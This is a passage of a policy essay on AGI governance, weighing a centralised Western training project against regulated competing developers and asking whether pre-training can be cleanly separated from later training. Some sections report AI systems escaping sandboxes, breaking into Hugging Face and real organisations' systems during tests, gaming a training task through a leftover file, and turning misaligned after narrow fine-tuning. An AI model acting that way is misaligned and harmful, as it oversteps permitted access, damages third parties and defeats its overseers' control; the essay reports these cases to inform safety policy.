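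Hausenloy and colleagues think that evaluating a system after training is too late, because its abilities might grow rapidly during the run. They want constant oversight and a way to abort training partway. The institution would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and build more capable ones only after showing that those were safe. Its first products would be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which it would check for danger before sharing with all members. General-purpose systems would come later, and member states would deploy them.

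The plan for sharing benefits gives companies no right to adapt these systems. Selling access would also be difficult because MAGIC's hardware would be cut off from the internet for security. One version includes a "compute bank" that would give outsiders remote, monitored access to computing power, but not to MAGIC's models. The institution would therefore avoid the draws that downstream companies might add, but it would also lose almost all the competition that the 2024 proposal is meant to keep.

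The authors compare MAGIC with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which concentrates equipment in one place and controls access to it. Other researchers have also used CERN as a model for an international AI project. The comparison makes sense for sharing an expensive machine, but it doesn't help much in deciding who may use the results, because a "CERN for AI" could publish its models, keep them secret or license them to companies. Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses.

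A central body could also decide when to train and release models without putting all the researchers in one team. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. One reader of the 2024 note favoured a similar idea from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition would build several AGIs at the same time on separate computing clusters. This would mean more draws than building a single system, but the coalition could compare the systems and stop them all together. It would also preserve some of the independent attempts that Hadshar wants.

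## The case for several developers under regulation

The limited project and Intelsat for AGI would both put all frontier training in the West under one project. In their 2024 Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power.

### Rivals as a safeguard

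Their main argument, which also underlies their doubts about the limited project, is that a government can repeal a duty to share models, whereas a developer with rivals has to offer good products to survive. Ending the monopoly later might not help much, because by then the project would have the chips, the staff and the best models, and a new competitor would have to start from almost nothing.

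Having several independent developers would also make it harder for anyone to seize power illegally. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a single project, working closely with the US government, could help a small group stage a coup and then rule permanently. Even without a coup, a single project would give fewer people a say in how society develops.

But competition protects the public in this way only while the developers have similar capabilities, and an intelligence explosion could put one of them too far ahead for the others to catch up. To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar suggest outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its models, cheap API access to its near-frontier models, and forced sales of older weights. These are also rules that the government would have to enforce against a very powerful company. Keeping several developers may therefore only delay the problem that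 makes a single project so worrying.

The main drawback of not merging the West's developers is that they would keep racing each other. Davidson and Hadshar think that regulation could reduce the harm from racing, and that competition also has good effects on safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer, though Scher's example of people switching to models that lied suggests that this last incentive is weak.

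How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher. Someone who put it at 50% could accept all their claims about power and still prefer a merger.

They also admit that without a merger, regulation may fail to reduce racing, since good regulation is hard and the study of catastrophic AI risk is still young. Both a good single project and good regulation of several developers would depend on the US government doing its job well. A government too careless to keep one project within its limits might regulate four companies just as badly. The choice would then be between one project with unchecked power and several companies racing without effective regulation.

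### Whether developers would merge anyway

Some people want to design a good single project now because they expect one to emerge whatever anyone does. One reason to expect this is that training may become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. Davidson and Hadshar reply that this depends on how much customers spend on the models. Suppose training costs each developer $100 billion and customers spend $250 billion in total. Two developers could take $125 billion each and still make a profit, but three splitting the market equally could not.

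This assumes that total spending stays the same. If competition cut prices and total revenue fell by a third, two developers would each receive about $83 billion and lose money. High costs could therefore mean that only one developer could operate profitably, even if customers were willing to pay much more than training costs. However, competition law makes monopolies hard to form, and competing developers may find cheaper methods.

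People also argue that the US government can protect national security without owning AI companies. It will probably want a large role in AGI, but it could work with these companies through contracts and partnerships, as it already does with private arms manufacturers.

### Innovation, bureaucracy and China

A single project would probably try fewer ideas. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) reviewed research on how competition affects innovation. Competition gives companies a reason to invent things, but very strong competition can leave them too little profit to pay for research, and makes the results easier to copy. Innovation therefore tends to rise with competition up to a point and then fall. Large firms spend more on research but mostly improve products they already sell, while small firms are more likely to introduce something new.

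The American telephone monopoly AT&T had one of the most inventive laboratories in history, partly because its profits could pay for research with no immediate use. But AT&T withheld the answering machine, the speakerphone and fibre-optic cable, fearing that they would hurt its business. The limited project would have less reason to withhold inventions because it would have no products to protect. It might still stick with a method that its managers had spent years developing, and no other Western developer could prove them wrong by pre-training a better model.

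Corrigan also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. He thinks the US is already partly there, since its leading companies have concentrated on ever-larger language models. In his view, a more varied American industry might have produced a competitor like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheaper models rivalled American ones. Having several developers therefore doesn't guarantee different approaches, but a single project would leave companies no choice about which one to use.

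A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic. Some delay might be welcome if it gave researchers more time to test models, but it would also reduce the lead over China. Davidson and Hadshar think a bigger lead makes it easier to slow down at the most dangerous stage, so moving faster early on can reduce racing later.

Merging US developers would speed up their work by pooling chips, but China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. Suppose the US is 12 months ahead. If pooling chips speeds the US up by six months, bureaucracy slows it by three, and a merger in China speeds China up by six, the US lead falls to nine months. If China had too few chips to speed up much, the lead would grow instead. Davidson and Hadshar expect centralisation to intensify the race with China overall, and say that China might blockade Taiwan to slow the US down.

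China could also steal the weights. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more government help with security, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it were large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller developers combined. Davidson and Hadshar think merging would do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to steal the weights and would have an even stronger motive if developers merged. The government could instead provide strong security for several developers or require them to pay for it. The limited project would lose much of any security advantage by giving its weights to private companies.

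### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues for leaving AGI to companies and letting people all over the world invest in them. He regards the present situation as an imperfect version of this model, so for him the practical question is often whether to resist a move away from it, such as nationalisation. The model has five elements:

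1. Investors from many countries own shares in the companies. Foreign governments can buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.
2. The host government makes it hard for itself to seize the companies. It promises not to nationalise them or tax them punitively, and they place some data centres abroad. Other countries might hold digital keys that let them shut down data centres in the US if enough of them agreed that it had broken its promises.
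3. The companies have stronger internal controls than usual. For example, their boards meet more often and have resources to investigate what the staff are doing.
4. The host government sets the rules for developing AI responsibly, and can block a product or stop the training of more advanced models. It may also form a partnership with the companies.
5. Governments add international agreements when they are useful and politically possible.

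Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, the government could help it by restricting its rivals' access to chips and letting it buy those rivals. The result would be a privately owned centralised project that also sold the finished products, which is what Davidson and Hadshar most want to avoid. Only the version with several companies is an alternative to merging.

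Bostrom thinks his model is more practical than an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs. A government project would need enormous public funding and would probably face opposition from the companies and their investors. It would also exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live outside the US. Even Americans might have little control over it. According to the first version of the paper, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and they learned very little.

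Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. For share ownership worldwide, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. His model looks slightly more equal by this measure, but it gives votes to people with money to invest, and he accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

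A CERN for AI would share several drawbacks of a Manhattan Project, including public funding and the need for a new kind of organisation. It would also have trouble keeping secrets if its staff came from all over the world. Intelsat was closer to a business, but treaties between governments take long to negotiate. Bostrom would rather use existing companies and property law, which people understand and courts already enforce. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders to defend the companies against seizure, because their money would be at risk.

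The same shareholders could be a problem for the regulators, since shareholders would also lose money if the government blocked a profitable model. Bostrom concedes that some countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI, because it might seem more legitimate to them than an American corporation and the US would not collect most of the tax.

One reader objected that the model amounts to letting companies do as they like, and provides no way to respond if one of them tries to take over the world. Bostrom answered that governments would still act, by regulating companies or partnering with them. In his model, both the company and the host government could stop a dangerous system, whereas in a Manhattan Project only the government could. He admitted that the model does not specifically address an AI that tries to take over on its own, which he considers a danger under all the proposals.

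The company's veto would be fairly weak if there were several companies. Bostrom acknowledges that when one refuses to develop a harmful product, another may develop it for profit. Most of the protection would then come from the government, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. His remedies include placing officials inside the companies and holding regular meetings with senior politicians. These might work, but they would also bring the companies closer to the government, which is one of Davidson and Hadshar's objections to a single project.

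Another reader thought it unfair to reward founders and early investors who, in his view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom responded that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on incomes above $1 trillion.

Several regulated developers would compete in pre-training as well as in fine-tuning and sales, where the limited project also allows competition. This would also spread the profits among investors in many countries. But the companies would keep racing each other, and could favour their own products over those of customers who build on their models. They would have no duty to share a near-frontier model with anyone.

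### Permission for larger training runs

Alongside the limited project, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that several developers could be required to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. They give the idea one sentence and don't explain how it would work.

Suppose three developers used 1,000, 600 and 300 units of effective compute to train their best models. Anyone may train a model with up to 1,000 units without permission. The leader wants to train one with 5,000, so it gives the regulator its test results and a safety plan. The regulator might refuse, or allow only 2,000 units until it has seen how that model behaves. While the leader waits, the other two can catch up.

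If the body then gave permission only to the leader, developers would race to apply first. Giving permission to anyone who met the same conditions would reduce the pressure to hurry, but developers might be less willing to pay for the research behind a larger model, since their rivals could follow almost immediately.

This design keeps one of the best features of a single project, because one body could still pause all frontier development by refusing every application. That body would have no models of its own, so it couldn't keep the best one for itself or give it a secret loyalty. Customers could still choose among several independently trained models. Monitoring would be no harder in principle than under a monopoly, where someone must also catch companies that train large models without permission.

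The drawback of having several developers is more draws from Scher's urn, since each would train a model at every new level. A limit on pre-training compute would also miss gains from post-training, as it would in the limited project. A corrupt regulator could create an unannounced monopoly by approving only its friends' applications. Published standards and a right of appeal would make this harder, but a government can change those rules too.

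### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio suggests that non-profit, non-governmental laboratories in several countries work together to protect democracy and human rights, and to defend people against AI systems that escape human control. He wants more than one laboratory so that a single failure cannot ruin the effort and nobody gains too much economic, political or military power. In *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy*, published in the Journal of Democracy, he warns that a few people controlling superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history.

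In principle, the laboratories could share safety methods and agree on when to stop, and still each train their own system. That would preserve more of the independence that Hadshar values than six versions of one pre-trained model would, unless the laboratories shared so much data and code that their systems failed in the same way.

Bengio wants strong international and democratic control of the network, but also wants its laboratories to be independent of governments. These aims could conflict if member governments disagreed about whether to release a system. He calls the network a "plan B", a defence in case powerful AI becomes dangerous. It would not by itself stop private companies from racing, so it is less ambitious than the coalition that a reader of the 2024 note had in mind, which would build the first AGIs itself.

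The network would also need a lot of computing power. The US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. A coalition without the US would therefore start far behind. But some governments are interested in working together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Canada's AI minister has separately called for coalitions to build AI as well as govern it.

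The network would keep the limited project's careful, coordinated testing and add variety in pre-training. Non-profit laboratories would also have less commercial reason to rush. But Bengio's outline gives private companies no right to adapt the models or sell access, so it doesn't guarantee the public wide access or low prices.

### Separate layers without a monopoly

The limited project relies on vertical separation, a rule that keeps the supplier of an essential input out of the markets that use it. A government can impose such a rule on several suppliers without merging them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They want the government to set rules for these layers in advance, as it has for railways and telephone networks, because suing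 companies after they have abused their power is likely to be less effective.

Narechania and Sitaraman consider the separation between cloud computing and the layers above it the most useful. Under a strict version, Google could not both rent out computing power and sell its own Gemini models. It would have to split off one of the businesses, and might also have to sell its stake in Anthropic. This kind of rule is relatively easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. The limited project would separate pre-training from most later training, a split within the model layer that Narechania and Sitaraman do not propose.

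Separation does not stop a supplier from charging too much or refusing to serve a customer it dislikes. Narechania and Sitaraman would add a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, with public prices that regulators might also control. They suggest it could cover models and APIs as well as chips and cloud computing. The two texts behind the limited project include no such rule. Without one, the project could give a favoured company its new model months before the others. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to compare how the project treated each company, and companies might be afraid to complain about their only supplier.

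Another of their tools is a public option, a service that the government provides in competition with private firms. A public cloud could rent computing power to researchers and small companies at a reasonable price, and private providers would lose customers if they charged much more. Japan has been building a supercomputer of this kind for AI companies. Narechania and Sitaraman propose public options for computing power and data, but the same idea could apply to models. Like the limited project, a public project could pre-train a model, test it and share it with any qualified company, but it would have no monopoly because private developers would continue to build their own models.

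A project that operated alongside private developers would give downstream companies another supplier. They could go elsewhere if it treated them badly, so it would have to compete for their business, and their access to its models would depend less on a rule guaranteeing it. But the project could not end the race between developers. It might even join the race, because few companies would want its models if they fell far behind.

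Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives, which belong to their users. If the downstream companies jointly owned a pre-training project, they would have little reason to overcharge themselves, and any profit would come back to them. But they would have good reason to keep new competitors out, so the cooperative would need to accept any company that met published conditions.

*Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Sitaraman, describes the model layer as more competitive than chips or cloud computing. Merging pre-training would therefore create a monopoly in one of the more competitive parts of the industry, then rely on sharing rules to replace some of the competition it removed. This makes little sense for someone who mainly fears monopoly. By Scher's reasoning, though, a rule that brings in more developers could make the world more dangerous.

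## Whether pre-training can be separated from later training

The limited project would stop the race between Western developers by reserving pre-training for a single body. This works only if pre-training largely determines what a model can do. If companies could make a model far more capable afterwards, they would probably race to do that instead.

Some reasons to doubt the assumption predate the proposal. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools. They estimated that most of these techniques improved a model as much as increasing its training computation more than fivefold would have, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates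 are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since begun to use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

### How developers divide training computation

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). They then began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the estimate is based on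 limited data and varies by benchmark.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI cites an estimate that computation for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from using 1% as much computation as pre-training to using the same amount in eight months. Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within about a year, because by then each further increase would add a lot to the total training budget.

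Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computation (Denain and Wu, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026). Some of the most recent figures come from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor is already much like a downstream company, because it takes a model with public weights and trains it further. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported that post-training used more computation than pre-training the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor says its own additional training made up 85% of the total computation, which would be about 5.7 times as much as Moonshot used (85 ÷ 15). It gives no count of operations to support this figure, and it has a commercial reason to emphasise its own contribution.

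Research on how best to divide a training budget gives pre-training a larger role. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess, which let them try many combinations with little compute. They pre-trained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A weak base model learned little from reinforcement learning, but once the base model was good, more pre-training brought smaller gains. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a simplified mathematical treatment, also gives pre-training the largest share when a developer plans all the stages together.

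Cursor's split is probably so different because Moonshot had already paid for the pre-training. Companies fine-tuning the centralised project's models would be in a similar position. They could not pre-train at the frontier, so they would spend their whole training budget on the later stages. The rule could therefore make later training a larger share of total training than it is at developers who do both stages themselves.

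### What later training adds

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares an earlier version of Cursor's model with the Kimi K2.5 base. On Cursor's own test, made from its engineers' real programming work, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3, compared with 63.9 for GPT-5.4 and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor therefore brought a base model it had not pre-trained up to about the level of the best competitors in one important field.

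The comparison favours Cursor because it trained its model with the same tools it used for the test. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line, the gain was smaller, from 47.3 to 61.7. But Composer 2.5 also came third in an outside ranking of coding agents, by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it has. If the base model already has the abilities, safety testers could find a dangerous one by letting the model try a task many times, but even thorough testing of the base model would miss abilities that reinforcement learning adds later.

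Shen and colleagues measured how often a model solved a puzzle on its first attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the first figure, but in the larger models it barely changed the second. On hard puzzles, however, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before. Cursor found that reinforcement learning improved both the average result and the best of several attempts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also supports the view that reinforcement learning can make new tasks possible, though it describes the data on scaling it up as thin.

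Greater reliability can be dangerous even without new abilities. Suppose that breaking into a computer network takes 20 steps, and a model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts. If further training raises that rate to 98%, it completes the attack in about 67% of attempts. Testers who saw only the first version might reasonably conclude that the model posed little threat.

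Pre-training still gives whoever controls it a lot of influence. In the chess experiments, models with better pre-training ended up stronger and improved faster during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. A company with an old base model would therefore struggle to catch up with an equally skilled company with a new one. Even so, a rule that keeps companies ten times behind in pre-training might not keep them far behind in capability. By Epoch AI's estimate, reasoning training could make up most of that gap if the project had not used it on its own model.

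Observers also disagree about how much recent progress comes from training. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major gains to increased reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that letting models compute for longer when they answer has contributed more. If he is right, a company could get much better results without changing the weights, and no restriction on training would prevent it.

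### Where developers found danger in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the level of cyber capability that OpenAI classes as critical. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller runs and studied how the models behaved. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

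Anthropic took a similar step when it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. An environment is the simulated setting in which a model attempts its tasks, such as a computer with files to edit and programs to run.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found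 weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a detailed argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases, but OpenAI treats full ones as an aspiration because the behaviour of AI models is harder to predict.

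The reason for concentrating on this stage is that a model takes no actions in pre-training, while in reinforcement learning it may run code and use tools, and can sometimes score well by methods its developers did not intend. Models can also be dangerous outside reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI also restricted other work in which its models could run code or use the internet. Its concern was broadly with capable models that could act, whether in training, testing or ordinary use.

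This is awkward for the limited project, which would put its strictest control on the stage where the model acts least. Private companies would do much of the training that OpenAI and Anthropic had to stop. Scher's argument about repeated gambles would also apply, with each large training run counting as another gamble.

Cursor has already encountered a mild version of this problem. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a training task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted part of a program. The model found a leftover file and used it to work out what the missing code had looked like. Cursor's monitoring tools caught this and similar workarounds, and none caused harm. A more capable model that looked for shortcuts outside its environment could do real damage.

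Downstream companies could be required to take the same precautions as OpenAI, but these are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the models it monitors. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A large software company could probably afford this, but a firm that makes radiology tools might not be able to.

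Alternatively, companies could supply the tasks and scoring while the project did the reinforcement learning on its own secure machines. This would need fewer security teams and make it easier to stop a dangerous run. However, the project would see every company's methods and could delay any company's work. The proposers do not discuss either arrangement.

### Why the project would need post-training too

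The project could not avoid later training. A base model may fail to answer a tester who asks how to attack a computer network, but this would not show that the model is safe, because customers would use a version that follows instructions and operates tools. The testers therefore have to do some fine-tuning and reinforcement learning themselves to find out what the model could do after a company has trained it further.

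The 2024 comment allows for this, but it leaves scaffolding to the companies. Testers would need some scaffolding to find out whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack, so the ban on scaffolding would also need an exception for tests.

It is hard to say how much post-training the project would need to do for its safety tests. If several companies each planned a very large run in a different field, the project might have to spend as much as all of them together to see the results in advance. It could save money by predicting the results from the pre-trained model. In the chess experiments, a model's error on human games after pre-training predicted its score after reinforcement learning well. Cursor found a similar relationship in three versions of a smaller coding model. But these results concern general performance, and a tester needs to know about particular dangerous skills, including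 ones that the base model rarely shows but might show often after further training.

By the end of testing, the project would have a capable assistant, and probably a capable agent, on its own machines. The only difference from a commercial product might be that nobody outside the project could use it. An inspector enforcing a ban on unnecessary post-training would therefore have to judge why staff had done each training run. A ban on supplying the resulting models to customers would be much easier to check, through contracts, payments and network records, but it would not restrict how the project used the models internally.

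### Three ways to draw the line

The law could limit companies by the kind of training they do, by how much computation they use, or by what the resulting model can do. The table shows how each rule would apply to three imaginary companies. In this example, the project's model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and the computation rule lets companies use at most a third of that amount for further training.

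| Planned training | Rule based on activity | Rule based on computation | Rule based on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital supplier fine-tunes the model on scans, using 10²³ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A software firm pre-trains its own small forecasting model, using 10²² FLOP | Banned unless small models are exempt | Allowed | Allowed |
| A security firm uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to teach the model to find software flaws | Allowed | Allowed | Probably restricted |

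A rule based on activity, which would bar companies from pre-training, is closest to the original proposal. However, pre-training is not always distinct from later stages. Before starting reinforcement learning, Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 what it calls "continued pretraining" on a large collection of code. This applies the method of ordinary pre-training to a model that someone else has already trained. A strict ban would stop this, but if the ban exempted training that began with the project's weights, companies could do any amount of pre-training.

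The stages may also become harder to tell apart. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared staged training with a unified method in small experiments on puzzles. The unified method did better with small and large budgets, while staged training sometimes did better with medium ones. Both approaches included the same initial pre-training, so the experiments are not evidence that pre-training will disappear. But a law that named each later stage could soon be out of date.

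Many companies also pre-train models that pose no obvious threat. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* gives the example of Datadog, which monitors other firms' computer systems and has trained its own models on the resulting data. The largest has 2.5 billion weights, compared with about a trillion in Kimi K2.5. A sensible ban on pre-training would exempt models this small, so it would need a threshold for size or computation anyway.

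The European Union already has a rule based partly on computation. Its AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model certain duties, such as documenting how it trained the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the Act. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to the FAQ. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

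The one-third figure is only a guide. The law firms Slaughter and May, in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, and CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, explain that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Such a modification is legal, and the company usually has to document only its own changes and data. If the Act treats the original model as posing systemic risk, the company has to meet all the extra duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

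Suppose the limited project adopted the same fraction as a limit. If the project used 10²⁷ FLOP, each company could add up to one third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁶. Five companies that each added 3 × 10²⁶ separately would produce five models with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training each. If each company instead passed its version to the next, together they would add 1.5 × 10²⁷, which is 1.5 times what the project used, and the last model would have 2.5 × 10²⁷. A rule that counted only each company's own contribution would allow this, so the limit would have to count all the training since the model left the project.

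When a company cannot know or estimate the original model's training computation, the European guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the project kept its training computation secret, each of the five companies would therefore be about 90 times over the threshold instead of just under it.

The European rule also applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, all further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A law that copied this rule would limit the companies' post-training but not the project's, so it would need a separate restriction on the project.

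One third is also a very generous safety limit. In Epoch AI's example, $2 million of reasoning training made a $20 million base model as good as one that had cost $200 million to pre-train. A company could therefore spend 10% of the original cost and match the gain from ten times as much pre-training, unless the project had already done this training. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

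Regulators would have trouble counting the computation as well. Denain and Wu assume that chips run less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. If chips reach 10% of their top speed in reinforcement learning and 25% in pre-training, reinforcement learning takes 2.5 times as many chip-hours for the same number of operations. A regulator who looked only at chip-hours could therefore overestimate the amount of reinforcement learning. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count related work, such as using a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the final training runs for released models accounted for about 10% to 23% of spending on computation for research and development. Most of the rest went on other research, such as experiments, which a limit on the final run would not cover.

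A rule based on measured capability is closer to what people are worried about. It could cover gains from better scaffolding and longer reasoning as well as from training. OpenAI already uses capability to decide which training runs need its new monitoring. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls for mandatory national regulation based on capability.

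The measurements depend on who makes them. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 with Cursor's software and 73.0 according to Moonshot. Composer 2 scored 73.7. Cursor's training therefore added 8.6 points by the first measurement and 0.7 by the second. If a law restricted any company that raised a score by five points, whether Cursor had broken it would depend on the testing software. A regulator would have to use the same software for everyone and keep improving it so that the tests did not underestimate newer models.

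Capability tests can also come too late, since dangerous behaviour may appear during training. A better arrangement would use computation to decide which runs to test, then test the model at intervals during training. The proposers do not suggest this, though it follows fairly naturally from the European approach. The trigger would have to be much lower than a third. For the 10²⁷ FLOP model, a trigger of 1% would be 10²⁵ FLOP, which would exempt the hospital supplier and require all five companies in the example to submit to testing before they finished training.

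## Whether safety tests hold after companies change the model, and who answers for harm

Customers would often use different weights from the ones the project's testers approved. A company that fine-tunes the model, trains it with reinforcement learning or gives it new tools changes the system they tested. Some of the testers' findings would still apply to the new version, but others could be out of date within days.

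### What a test before hand-over can show

A test result that shows a dangerous capability stays valid longest. If testers get a model to carry out a cyberattack, other people with the weights could probably get it to do so too. Failing to find a capability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may not have had the right tools, time or examples. The result also applies only to the version they tested.

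Rare behaviour is hard to find even in that version. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A model that passes 3,000 trials might still misbehave once in every 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times a day in a product with a million daily uses.

Even rarer failures can matter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found six runs in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. If all the runs had been alike, a team that did only 3,000 would have had about a 12% chance of seeing at least one break-in.

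Fine-tuning changes a model's safeguards more easily than its abilities. It is unlikely to make a model forget how to program, but it can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, sometimes unintentionally. If the project's model refuses to help with weapons during testing, that is therefore weak evidence that the version a company sells will also refuse. Test results are more likely to hold if they show that the model doesn't know enough to help, though further training may supply the knowledge.

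### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes when people asked it about other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a later study, reports that the effect appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a set of 48. The 6% is probably the fairer figure, because the researchers fixed those 48 questions before they saw any answers.

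Presenting the same flawed code as material for a security course removed most of the wider effect. An inspector who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful training from harmless training.

These results count against any rule that requires new tests only after a lot of training. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a frontier model, far below the European one-third threshold. A software firm that checked only whether its model had become better at programming would also have missed the change.

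However, the effect may be partly predictable. The 2026 study found that four unrelated kinds of narrow training all drew on one pattern of internal activity, which was already present in the model before fine-tuning. When the researchers suppressed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one question badly and another normally. The model's internal activity before the narrow training predicted some of this variation.

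If these findings hold for frontier models, the project could give each company a list of likely weak spots and perhaps a safer way to fine-tune. It could enforce the safer method if companies fine-tuned on its machines, but a company with its own copy of the weights could ignore the method.

### Testing the worst version in advance

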